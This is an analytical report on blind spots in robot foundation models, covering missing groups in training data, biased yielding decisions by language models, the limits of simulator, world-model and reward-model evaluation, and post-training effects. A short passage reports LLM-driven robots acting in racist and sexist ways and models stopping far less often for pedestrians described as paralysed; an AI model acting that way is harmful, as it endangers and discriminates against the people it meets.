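There is less evidence about disabled people, partly because the major driving datasets do not label them separately. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator with wheelchair and cane users, built because recordings from real vehicles rarely include them. *AVA*, by the organisers of a 2023 workshop (Ohn-Bar, Gurari and colleagues), likewise describes people with mobility aids as mostly absent from large pedestrian datasets. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a somewhat closer match for robots, a collection of more than 17,000 images from hospitals and other indoor settings that includes people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames.

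*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents a new outdoor dataset and scores seven detectors trained on it, from 0 to 100, on how well they found, classified and located people. The best score for people in self-propelled wheelchairs was 72.2, but the best for cane users was only 14.0, and the detectors often confused them with pedestrians without mobility aids. A robot that makes this mistake might steer around the person without leaving room for the cane.

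These scores don't measure how often an ordinary detector would miss a wheelchair user, because Liu and colleagues first trained the detectors on their own images. Graduate students played the users in a university car park on a single day. Experienced wheelchair users move differently, so a dataset that includes the equipment may still misrepresent the people who use it.

*Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) comes closest to robotics. The project found that leading perception models failed on people with mobility aids. In its public competition, the best score for canes was 8% as of May 2023, though newer models may do much better.

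### What a robot does after noticing someone

A robot may detect someone correctly and still treat them worse than others. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of 3,157 street scenes and asked whether the car should stop. Within each scene, they changed only the description of the pedestrian.

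Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female, 92% of those whose gender was not mentioned, and only 10% of those described as paralysed. The wording may partly explain the 10% figure, since a paralysed person about to walk across a road is an odd scenario unless the text mentions a wheelchair. Llama 3.1 stopped for paralysed pedestrians 95% of the time and for people with any other disability at least 99.6%. GPT-4o, by far the largest model in the test, nearly always stopped, and the differences between groups were mostly insignificant.

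Small models that take images, tested in the same study, rarely chose to stop, even in scenes where they had already answered that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. Each model's median stopping rate across groups was between 1% and 30%. This suggests that what a model states in one answer does not reliably guide its next decision, which is also a risk for VLAs built on such models.

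Answering yes-or-no questions is very different from controlling a robot arm. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) warns, by inference from other systems, that humanoids' face detection, gaze tracking and voice recognition may inherit known biases. The evidence is more direct for robots that use CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* describes earlier work in which such robots behaved in racist and sexist ways when commands referred to people with terms such as "criminal" or "homemaker".

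### Homes and belongings

Object recognition works less well in poorer homes. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested commercial and open systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from families around the world, labeled with each family's income. Accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Some items looked different, such as dish soap in a bar instead of a bottle, and others were in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

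A robot may fail to recognise an object, or recognise it and still handle it badly. A robot that mistakes a bar of soap for food may put it in the fridge. One that recognises the soap but has only practised with bottles may reach for the right object and then squeeze it out of its gripper. Pretraining on web images can help with recognition, but it does not teach the robot how to grip the soap.

Larger collections don't automatically include more kinds of home. Deng and Zhou warn that even a million hours of video can favour certain regions, income levels, household routines and body types, and can create an "illusion of universality". Their published statistics cover activities, scenes, viewpoints and motion, but not countries or incomes. Reka has a better way of adding variety. Its collectors film at home, so each new collector usually adds a new kitchen. But collectors must join its paid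 network and pass an assessment, and the dataset does not record their incomes.

### Are web pretraining and egocentric video closing the gaps?

There are fairly strong reasons for optimism. VLAs start from models trained on enormous numbers of web images, which show far more people and objects than any robot dataset. Egocentric video has also grown rapidly. RekaDaily-10k has about three times as many hours as Ego4D, and Egocentric-100K has 27 times as many.

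However, more web data had not closed the geographic gap in object recognition by 2023. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 100 vision models on household objects from around the world. All of them, including versions of CLIP, were 7 to 20 percentage points less accurate in some regions than in others. The gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest, because accuracy had improved most in regions where it was already high. Current models may have smaller gaps. Retraining only a model's last layer on more representative images, which takes little compute, reduced the gap by over two-thirds, but a developer has to know about the gap to choose those images.

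Deng and Zhou tested whether egocentric human video can replace robot data. They trained one copy of an image-and-text model on 1,000 hours of this video and another on 100 hours of robot recordings. They then trained a policy from each copy on the same 34 hours of robot demonstrations and compared how well the policies predicted demonstrations left out of training. The policy that started from human video did as well as the other, and slightly better on several groups of tasks. This is good evidence that the video is useful for training robot control. But they did not report running the policies on a robot or compare results for different kinds of home.

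Tests on working robots have covered few kinds of home. Khazatsky and colleagues tested one task, cooking lentils, in a researcher's real kitchen, with 50 demonstrations of the task to train on. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that were absent from its training data. Those tests show that a policy can work in a new home, but not how much its success depends on that home resembling the roughly 100 where the company recorded data.

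The evidence on bystanders is less direct, because the studies that measured gaps mainly tested detectors on images or asked models questions about street scenes. None tested whether a robot arm trained on shared data slows down for a child's hand as reliably as for an adult's.

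## Would the usual tests reveal a shared blind spot?

A test can reveal a blind spot only if it includes the situation the training data lacked, and only if someone notices the robot failed. The most common tests often fail one or both conditions. Developers run policies in simulated kitchens, in world models that generate video of what the robot would do, and on real robots in laboratories, and they increasingly use another model to score the results. These methods are good at showing which of two policies is better, but much worse at showing a failure both policies share.

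### What the tests share with the training data

SIMPLER, the simulator in which three policies reached for the same Coke can, tests policies trained on real recordings. Li, Hsu and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) how they recreated the settings of the Fractal and Bridge datasets. They put photographs of the real settings behind the simulated objects, took common objects from Objaverse, an online library of 3D models, and tuned the simulated arm until it reproduced movements from the recordings. They also chose tasks typical of the training datasets. This is a sensible way to measure how well a policy learned its data, but a situation missing from Fractal and Bridge will probably be missing from the test too.

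RoboCasa365 overlaps even more with its training data. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides 365 kitchen tasks and more than 2,000 hours of simulated training demonstrations. The test therefore cannot expose errors that a policy learned from the simulated physics. The 2,500 training kitchens combine 50 floor plans with 50 sets of fittings, and all the floor plans come from homes listed on the American property site Zillow.

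*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) provides 120 tabletop tasks, built on Isaac Lab, for policies fine-tuned on DROID. Its scenes match DROID's camera positions and have a similar office-like background. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 230,000 indoor scenes, and nearly all of its object models come from Objaverse. It excludes objects that kept jittering and tasks that DROID's robot could not physically do. Excluding these makes comparisons fairer, but it also leaves out some of what the simulator handles badly.

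A world model has no physics engine, but it may share recordings or a pretrained model with the policy it tests. In *RoboWorld* (2026), only the first image comes from a real scene, and the model generates the rest as the policy acts. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach with Google's policies and video generator, and cites an earlier evaluator from the humanoid maker 1X. One version of another world model, Ctrl-World, is pretrained on DROID. If a policy is unprepared for a child's hand because DROID shows almost no people, a world model trained on DROID may also predict poorly what happens when one appears.

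Tests on real robots avoid errors in simulated physics, but laboratories often run them in settings familiar from the training data. *AutoEval* (2025), for example, describes a WidowX arm that runs trials without human supervision, and one of its settings is a sink from the Bridge dataset.

| Test | Physics | Overlap with training sources |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | SAPIEN simulator; some tests repeated in Isaac Sim | Scenes from Fractal and Bridge |
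| RoboCasa365 | MuJoCo | Simulator and object library |
| RoboLab | Isaac Lab | DROID's camera positions and type of background |
| MolmoSpaces | MuJoCo, Isaac Sim or ManiSkill | DROID's robot; simulators that developers also train in |
| World models | Learned from video | Sometimes recordings or a pretrained model |
| Automatic judges | None | Often the same kinds of pretrained model |
| Real-robot trials | Real | Sometimes the robot and the room |

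A shared physics engine matters little for a policy that learned only from real recordings, but it matters more for one trained in simulation. Developers can now train and evaluate policies with the same software. Docca presents Isaac Lab 3.0 as a tool for both, and *Isaac Lab* describes an extension, Arena, for large-scale evaluation. Docca also reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 ranks among the top three models on three benchmarks, RoboCasa365, RoboLab and MolmoSpaces. NVIDIA researchers helped build the first two.

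### How well simulated scores match real ones

Researchers validate a simulated test by running several policies both in simulation and on real robots. They usually report two correlations between the two sets of scores. Pearson's r is 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and Spearman's ρ is 1 when the policies rank in the same order in both.

| Simulated test | Compared with | r | ρ |
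|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, Google's robot | Matching real trials | 0.92 | – |
| MolmoSpaces, picking up objects | 752 RoboArena trials | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| RoboLab | RoboArena rankings | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| *RoboWorld* | RoboArena rankings | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Isaac Lab, pushing a T-shaped block | Matching real trials | 0.65 | – |
| Isaac Lab, routing a rope | Matching real trials | 0.24 | – |

Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, they find the policies that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it and take the largest difference from it in real success rate. They then average these differences over all policies. SIMPLER scored 0.056 on Google's robot, so a policy's worst ranking error involved a real difference of only 5.6 percentage points on average.

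Some of these correlations are based on very few policies. RoboLab's perfect ρ comes from four, and a simulator that ranked four policies at random would get the order right one time in 24. Three of the six policies in the SIMPLER comparison were the same model at different stages of training, one of them at the very beginning. Policies that differ so much in ability are easy to rank. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson's r can be unstable when policies have similar success rates.

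A comparison in *AutoEval* was less favourable to SIMPLER, whose scores agreed less well with human-run trials than the unattended robot's scores did. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which builds simulated scenes from videos in Bridge, DROID and another dataset, reports a very small real-world check of three policies on one task. Two succeeded and one failed, both in simulation and in reality.

The match is worst for soft objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the source of the Isaac Lab figures in the table, used Isaac Lab as a baseline for its own simulator. In Isaac Lab, the rope had to be modeled as a chain of jointed parts, and a third task, with a plush toy, was left out of the comparison because it did not run stably. The paper's own simulator achieved correlations above 0.9, so soft objects are not beyond simulation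 in general. But SIMPLER concentrates on rigid objects and RoboLab omits cloth, cables and bags, so good scores on either are little evidence of how well a policy handles laundry.

### Why a correct ranking can hide a shared failure

Li and colleagues wanted SIMPLER to show which policy is better, not to reproduce each policy's real success rate. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still miss a failure they all share.

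Suppose a share g of real situations is missing from the simulator and every policy fails in all of them. Suppose also that the simulator is exactly right about everything else. Then for every policy,

real success rate = (1 − g) × simulated success rate.

| Policy | Simulated | Real, if g is 4% | Real, if g is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 48.0% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 67.2% | 42% |
| C | 90% | 86.4% | 54% |

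The two correlations are exactly 1 in both cases, with no ranking errors. By these measures the simulator looks flawless, even when all three policies fail in 40% of real situations because of something it doesn't model.

Suppose a policy D scores 89% in simulation but was also trained on the missing situations, so it succeeds in 89% of them too. D ranks below C in simulation, although it is better in reality. A comparison with real trials can therefore expose a gap that only some policies have. If every maker trained on the same source, there may be no policy like D to compare with.

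Li and colleagues' own checks show that a ranking of policies depends little on accurate physics. They varied the mass of a Coke can, the friction of the gripper's fingers and the friction in a cabinet's joints. The policies' success rates changed by up to 15%, but the simulated and real results stayed closely correlated. This is reassuring for a developer choosing between policies, but it also means that a good correlation is weak evidence that the simulated friction is accurate.

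The real trials have gaps as well. The correlations for MolmoSpaces, RoboLab and *RoboWorld* are all measured against RoboArena's real trials, which cover only the scenes its evaluators set up. If no evaluator tried a soft-close drawer, leaving it out of the simulation does not lower any of the three correlations.

### World models that predict success for actions that fail

World models can test robot policies without a robot or a hand-built scene. *RoboWorld* reports that repeating RoboArena's tests for eight policies took 100 hours of processor time on a high-end GPU, with GPT-4o scoring the videos. But a world model trained mostly on successful attempts may generate a video of success for an action that would fail on a real robot.

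*World Models Dream of Success*, an October study by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), measured this. They took successful demonstrations and altered the commands from a certain moment on, for example by loosening the grip, releasing an object early or tilting the wrist. They varied the severity of each change and ran the altered commands in a simulator or on a real arm to see whether the task still succeeded. Then they checked what the world models predicted for the same commands.

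Cosmos Policy is a model that scores actions by predicted success. In simulation tests before repair, it predicted success for about 80% of 484 actions that failed. Given one successful and one failing action, it scored the successful one higher about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

The repair trained the model further on the altered commands and their true outcomes, including commands that still succeeded, without changing the model's design. The table compares repaired models with models trained further for the same length of time on ordinary data. On the real arm, the task was to pick up and place a cup. Xu and colleagues used Ctrl-World for this task and checked whether its predicted image was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure.

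| Wrong predictions | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures predicted to succeed | 80% | 30–43% over four training runs, average 38% |
| Simulated successes predicted to fail | 31% | 38% in the main run |
| Real failures with success-like predictions | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The image comparison probably exaggerates the problem on the real arm. In the first half of those tests, three people judged the videos without knowing which model had made them. For the 15 failing actions, they saw success in eight of the videos from a model adapted to the scene but not repaired, and in none from the repaired model.

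The repair was incomplete. It had used no altered demonstrations from the LIBERO-10 set of tasks, and on those tasks the model still could not distinguish success from failure, predicting failure for 99% of the actions that succeeded. Repairing predictions for a cup did not clearly improve them for a cube. In another simulator, one version of the repair made the model worse at controlling the robot, which opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

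The type of failure data also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 of their failed altered demonstrations with training on 140 ordinary failures by a policy. The model wrongly predicted success for 47% of failing actions after the first and 67% after the second. This is probably because an altered demonstration shares its opening with a successful one, so the model can learn that changing the action changed the result. But the two sets also differed in other ways, such as the kinds and timing of failures.

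An over-optimistic world model can still rank policies correctly. If it turns 80% of every policy's failures into successes, policies that really succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time will score 84%, 90% and 96%. The correlation is again exactly 1. Xu and colleagues did not test rankings, so their results don't contradict the high correlation for *RoboWorld*, but they show why taking a world model's success rate literally would be risky. If several makers test their robots in the same world model, they may all be falsely reassured in the same way.

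### Who decides that the robot succeeded?

A simulator can score success from objects' positions, but the scoring rule may be lenient. In MolmoSpaces, an object counts as picked up once it has risen 1 cm, and a drawer counts as closed even if it is still 15% open. Kim and colleagues also found that policies sometimes completed a task and then undid it, so the score depended on when the attempt ended.

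Developers increasingly use robotic reward models to judge from images whether a robot, real or in generated video, has done what it was told. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best compared complete attempts well enough to be useful for selecting data. They were worse at following what happened during an attempt, and none flagged when the camera angle hid the decisive moment.

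Many of these models learn to measure progress from videos of successful demonstrations. In these videos, later frames are nearly always closer to the goal, so a model can do well in training by raising its scores as time passes. Liang and colleagues found that moment-by-moment scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task. A plate that reaches the rack and then slides off could therefore keep a high score. Some developers try to prevent this by reversing or repeating parts of the training videos, or by adding failed attempts.

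Liang and colleagues note that a judge model can reject only the kinds of failed endings that its negative examples cover. If those examples show only dropped cups, the judge may accept an attempt that leaves the cup on the wrong shelf.

The judge can also share weaknesses with the policy, because both often start from models pretrained on images and text. Some judges use the policy's own internal representation of the scene. If the policy represents a clean plate and a greasy one in the same way, such a judge may be unable to tell them apart either.

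### What 300 successes prove

Suppose a robot completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The maker can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for situations like those in the trials.

Now suppose that 4% of real situations never appear in the test. The trials provide no information about them, and the robot might fail every time. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as

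0.96 × 0.99% + 0.04 × 100% ≈ 5%.

Three thousand flawless trials of the same kind would reduce the first term to about 0.1% but leave the second unchanged. A second maker's robot could pass the same test and fail in the same 4% of situations. If the two robots each failed independently 1% of the time, both would fail in only 0.01% of cases. The makers would infer that rate from their tests, but the true rate of joint failure could be 4%, or 400 times as high.

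Random sampling from real situations would find such a gap quickly, since 74 trials give a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing situations. But laboratories rarely sample this way, because it is much easier to run many trials in one place. If 4% of kitchens have a certain kind of drawer, and a maker runs its 300 trials in ten randomly chosen kitchens, there is a 66% chance that none of the ten has that drawer. For features of a building, testing in more kitchens helps more than running more trials in each.

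### Finding gaps that nobody thought to test

Trials at outside sites bring in rooms and objects that the developer didn't choose. RoboArena runs such trials on real robots, but its evaluators all work at universities, so it could miss the same kinds of homes that DROID lacks.

Developers can also search for conditions that cause failure. Yang and colleagues randomly varied the cameras and object positions in RoboLab and trained a model to estimate which conditions went with success. The policies depended heavily on the wrist camera being in its usual place. When it moved, π0.5 succeeded in 60% of attempts, π0-FAST in 25% and π0 in 10%. When the outside camera moved instead, the figures were 85%, 45% and 50%. Kim and colleagues found the same dependence in MolmoSpaces, where covering the wrist camera reduced π0.5's success rate to 2% and covering the outside camera reduced it to 20%. All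 three policies come from Physical Intelligence and were fine-tuned on DROID, so these tests don't show whether the data or the design is responsible.

The training data can guide the search for blind spots. Kim and colleagues reworded instructions to make them more or less like those in DROID. π0 came within one percentage point of π0.5 when the wording was common in DROID, but fell 14 points behind when it was less common. π0.5 itself did worse as the arm's starting position moved away from DROID's default.

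Tests in simulation may reveal an unsuspected weakness that also appears on a real robot. Li and colleagues noticed that one version of Octo never succeeded in SIMPLER when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one set of corrected colours. RT-1-X, trained on the same pool of data, was less sensitive to the change. When they wrapped a real arm in gift paper, Octo's performance again suffered more than RT-1-X's.

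Records from robots at work aren't limited to the conditions that a search's designers chose to vary. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses one model to explain each failure from images and another to sort the explanations into recurring types. The method also flags failures that fit no type, which could point to something new. On a set of kitchen failures, the explanations agreed with those of experts in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of cases on a real arm. The paper also applies the method to car crashes and indoor navigation. The method's main weakness is that it starts from known failures, so it would miss a broken glass that an automatic judge had recorded as a success.

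One maker's records also can't show whether other makers' robots have the same problem. To find out, makers would have to share incidents in enough detail for others to recreate them. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind, though it would not need many incidents. If a second maker put its robot in 20 situations where the first maker's robot had failed, then at the failure rates from the earlier worked example, a robot with the same gap would fail in about 13, and one whose failures were independent would fail in about one. Repeating the test with an equally reliable robot trained on different data would show how many of those 13 situations were hard regardless of training data.

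## Does a robot maker's own data remove the blind spots it inherits?

Makers usually post-train a shared model on data from their own robots, tasks and sites before installing it. This is the best reason to doubt that a gap in a shared source will affect many robots. A maker's own data may fill the gap, or different makers may fill different parts of it, so that their robots no longer fail in the same way.

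How much makers' own data helps depends on which parts of the shared gap each maker fills. In the earlier worked example, two robots each failed 5% of the time, mostly in the same 4% of situations, which both training sets lacked. Suppose each maker now fills half of that gap, so that its robot fails in that half no more often than it does outside the gap.

| What the makers repair | Each robot fails | Both fail |
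|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0% | 3.26% |
| The same half | 3.2% | 1.64% |
| Halves chosen at random | 3.2% | 0.86% |
| Opposite halves | 3.2% | 0.07% |

The rate of joint failure differs more than twentyfold between the last three rows.

### What post-training changes

In its simplest form, post-training is more imitation, on a small new dataset. If D is the set of new examples, training adjusts the policy's weights θ to reduce

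L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ log π_θ(a | s, T)

where π_θ(a | s, T) is the probability that the policy gives to the operator's action a, given the sensor readings s and the instruction T. Every term in the sum comes from D. If D contains no soft-close drawer, nothing in the sum directly corrects how the policy pulls one.

The policy's behaviour with that drawer may change anyway, because the same weights produce its movements in every situation. Practice on one stiff drawer could help with another. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) found that whether a policy adapted with very little data can handle a changed situation depends on whether the change requires new behaviour. Making the same movement in a different place doesn't require new behaviour, but pulling against a damper might.

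Makers often deliberately choose narrow data for post-training. *Physical AI* describes how π0's developers pretrained it on varied data from many robots to teach robustness and recovery, then post-trained it on curated demonstrations to teach precision. When a robot is trained this way, its response to a rare event depends mainly on the pretraining.

Teaching a robot a new task now takes very little data. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that were new to the robot. Without demonstrations, it completed 40 of them at least once, according to Docca. Yi gives its average success rate as 40%. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. The five demonstrations contained less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training took about half an hour on one consumer graphics card. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its On-Device 2 policy can adapt to a completely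 new robot body with a few hours of data.

These results show that a maker can quickly fill a gap it knows about, but they are weaker evidence about gaps it hasn't noticed. An average of 95% could mean that every task succeeds 95% of the time, or that two of the 50 always fail and the rest succeed 99% of the time. Makers may also inherit more blind spots when adaptation takes so little data. A company that needs three minutes of its own data for a task has less reason to record the hundreds of hours that might have included an unusual drawer.

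### Inside and outside the demonstrated setting

In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how far the benefits of post-training extend. They took a version of π0-FAST trained on DROID and taught it to wipe a whiteboard and to put plates in a rack, using roughly 50 and 100 demonstrations. They recorded the demonstrations for each task in a single environment, then tested the robot both there and with other objects, backgrounds and camera views. Standard methods succeeded in 70–80% of attempts in the original setting but only 30–50% on average under the changed conditions.

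The same pattern appears in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), where π0.5 learned a pick-and-place task. After post-training on real demonstrations alone, its success fell sharply with new kinds of object and new starting poses. Adding simulated variation reduced the drop.

When a policy does poorly outside its demonstrations, the fault may come from pretraining or from the new demonstrations, which were narrow too. Researchers can separate the two by changing the pretraining and keeping the post-training the same. Yadav and colleagues did this with the plates task. They pretrained one policy on 20,000 DROID episodes from Berkeley and Stanford, another on all of DROID, and used a third that had also learned from Physical Intelligence's larger private data. They then post-trained all three identically and blended each with its own pretrained version, as described below. More pretraining data made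 little difference to the gain from blending in the original setting but led to a significantly larger gain in new settings. This is one task in a few scenes, but it is fairly direct evidence that the contents of the pretraining data still matter in settings the maker's own data don't cover.

*EBench* (2026) compares policies with and without pretraining after both have trained on a benchmark's demonstrations. On its own tests, pretraining raised the success rates of otherwise identical policies by 9.0 to 25.1 percentage points. On LIBERO, π0 scored 94.1% with pretraining and 95.7% without. An easy benchmark like LIBERO can therefore make it look as if post-training has replaced everything a policy learned in pretraining.

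The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) made a similar comparison on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which policy they were testing. When the task was setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed one trained from scratch on all of them.

Pretraining didn't always help. At turning a simulated cup upside down, the post-trained policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time, much less often than the pretrained policy before post-training or the policy trained from scratch. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. Oddly, it stopped freezing when the researchers changed the test conditions. Neither training stage alone produced this fault, so a maker could not have found it by testing the shared model before adapting it.

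### Forgetting

Post-training can also remove abilities that the shared model had. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on a two-armed ALOHA robot. Before post-training, it reached for the correct cube in 80% of trials but never grasped one, probably because the grippers and camera position differed from those in its training data. The researchers then recorded 30 demonstrations of picking up cubes, totaling 2.2 minutes.

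| Test, 20 trials each | Before | After 30 demonstrations | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the cube | 0% | 65% | 90% |
| Reaches for the right unfamiliar object | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| Moves towards the container to place an object | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| Completes the pick-and-place task | 0% | 0% | 55% |

Training on the demonstrations, which covered grasping but not placing, fixed the grasp and erased the placing motion. The effect was larger in simulation, where average success on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6% after the policy learned to stack two blocks. Success on six of the ten tasks fell to zero.

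The last column shows Garg and colleagues' remedy. Before post-training, they let π0.5 attempt a wider range of tasks on the robot, recorded its movements, and mixed the recordings with the human demonstrations. Most attempts failed, but they still preserved the link between an instruction and the right kind of motion. In simulation, this restored the success rate on the ten earlier tasks to 70.6%.

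Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that pretrained policies forget little when they learn a series of tasks. But *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training an image-and-text model only on robot data cut its score on a test of recognising objects in pictures from 88.87% to 0.04%. The test asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognise objects.

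Forgetting could make different makers' robots less alike, because each would lose whatever its own data left out. But if most makers post-train on picking things up, their robots may all lose the same placing motion, a blind spot the shared model didn't have.

Most remedies for forgetting work by keeping the policy close to the shared model. Some developers leave the pretrained image-and-text model unchanged and train only a small module that produces movements, which, according to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), limits how fully the policy can adapt. Yadav and colleagues instead average the weights from before and after post-training:

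θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Here α sets how much of the new training to keep. The merged policies succeeded in more than 60% of attempts at the plates task in new settings and almost 80% at the whiteboard task, and they matched the original policy on 44 other real tasks.

This is a large improvement for any single robot. But a method that preserves a shared model's abilities cannot selectively leave out its errors. The policy in Garg and colleagues' study sometimes picked up an object again after placing it, because neither the demonstrations nor the rehearsed attempts showed the scene after a successful placement. Nobody appears to have measured whether merging or rehearsal makes robots from different makers fail together more often.

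### Failures that survive twenty hours of new data

In *χ0*, Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) post-trained π0.5 to flatten, fold and hang clothes, using about 20 hours of demonstrations per task, some 400 times as much as the three minutes in the GR00T 2 tests. Even with this much data, two kinds of failure remained common: the gripper went to the wrong part of the garment, or the robot kept repeating a movement that achieved nothing.

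Yu and colleagues blame the pretrained models, which they think lack precise spatial understanding and the ability to plan long tasks. They found that the starting model matters. π0 and π0.5 did well enough to build on, but four other open policies, including OpenVLA and UniVLA, almost never succeeded even after extensive post-training for the same work.

But the new data may have caused the two failures. Expert demonstrations contain few recoveries, and a shirt can look similar at different stages of folding, so a policy may repeat an earlier step. Yu and colleagues report that success rates varied between 20% and 60% with demonstration quality alone. Their additions, including recovery demonstrations and a score for progress within each stage, raised the success rate by nearly 250% over the π0.5 baseline. They did not train a policy from scratch on the same clothes, so the experiment can't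 show how much of the problem came from π0.5.

NVIDIA reduces such failures without retraining the policy. A separate reasoning model checks GR00T 2's progress and steps in when a part falls or the work stops. Yi reports that in tests with three kinds of toy, this raised the assembly success rate from 71–84% to 97–98%. But if many makers used the same reasoning model to supervise their robots, those robots would share whatever failures it missed.

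### More places, not just more hours

New places and objects help a maker fill unknown gaps more than extra repetitions do. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues used handheld grippers to record demonstrations in many environments with many objects. Performance in new settings rose roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same setting soon stopped helping. With data from 32 environments, policies for two tasks succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

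Later results mostly measure other things, such as hours of video in NVIDIA's scaling result for egocentric video, which could come from many homes or a few factories. The Toyota study varied the number of tasks in pretraining. When policies learned new tasks from 15% of the available demonstrations, performance rose steadily as the researchers pretrained on a quarter, half and then all of the institute's tasks, and rose again when they added data from Open X-Embodiment. They conclude that a maker with plenty of data for a particular task may need less pretraining. A maker's own data can therefore replace what it inherits, but only for tasks on which it has a lot of data.

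Developers can also change how much weight each existing dataset gets in training. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) sets these weights automatically, giving more to datasets on which a policy has the most room to improve compared with a reference policy. Policies trained this way on the datasets behind Google's RT-X models outperformed those trained with hand-chosen weights by 32% on average. Reweighting can help with situations that are rare in the existing datasets, but it cannot add situations that are missing from all of them.

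New data can introduce its own shortcut. If a maker films its own tasks from one camera position and takes the rest of its data from a public pool, the policy can identify the task from the camera view, much as π0 did in the experiment with the tissue and snack bags. Xing and colleagues advise varying objects and backgrounds independently within each dataset, and repeating the most important tasks and objects across datasets. A maker following this advice would film some of the pool's tasks on its own premises, even though its robot can already do them.

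### How private is private data?

Two makers with no recordings in common may still have very similar data, partly because they choose the same tasks. Yu and colleagues describe their shirt-folding task as a simpler version of Physical Intelligence's laundry task, their sorting task as an extension of another of the company's tasks, and their hanging task as an extension of one from a different project. Using similar tasks makes results easier to compare, but it also means several laboratories collect hours of recordings with T-shirts and few or none with wet towels.

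Shared equipment can also create blind spots in a maker's own data. The studies by Yu and colleagues and by Garg and colleagues both used ALOHA robots, and Yadav and colleagues used DROID's standard setup. Some of GR00T 2's pretraining data came from handheld grippers. A two-finger gripper cannot record a grasp that needs three fingers, no matter who uses it. Operators may also settle on the same technique. In one of the Toyota study's simulated tasks, every demonstration moves a coaster by pushing its side, which fails easily if the gripper is slightly too high or low.

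Makers can also buy recordings from the same firms. Docca names Noitom Robotics as a source of training data for EgoHand, NVIDIA's hand-tracking model, but makers rarely say who recorded their data. Sharing a supplier can make two makers more likely to miss the same things. Suppose 4% of homes have a certain kind of drawer, and a maker needs recordings from at least one such home. If it records in 50 randomly chosen homes, it will miss the drawer with probability 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%. Two makers that each choose 50 homes independently will both miss it only 1.7% of the time. If both buy recordings of the same 50 homes from one supplier, they will both miss it 13% of the time, almost eight times as often.

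No published study appears to compare the private data of two makers, so it isn't known which of these cases is closer to reality. The overlap in tasks and equipment is better documented than the overlap in suppliers, which is mostly inferred.

### Learning from robots at work

Robots in use produce a record of the policy's own mistakes, which demonstrations lack. Usually, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it gets stuck, and the correction becomes new training data. In work by Yu and colleagues, for example, operators stepped in after more than ten missed grasps in a row. Waiting for failures takes time, so the researchers also placed the robot in failed positions, such as with a half-dropped shirt, and recorded the recovery. This improved success with about as little effort as they had hoped, but the robot also retried more often, and the staged data covers only the failures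 that someone thought of.

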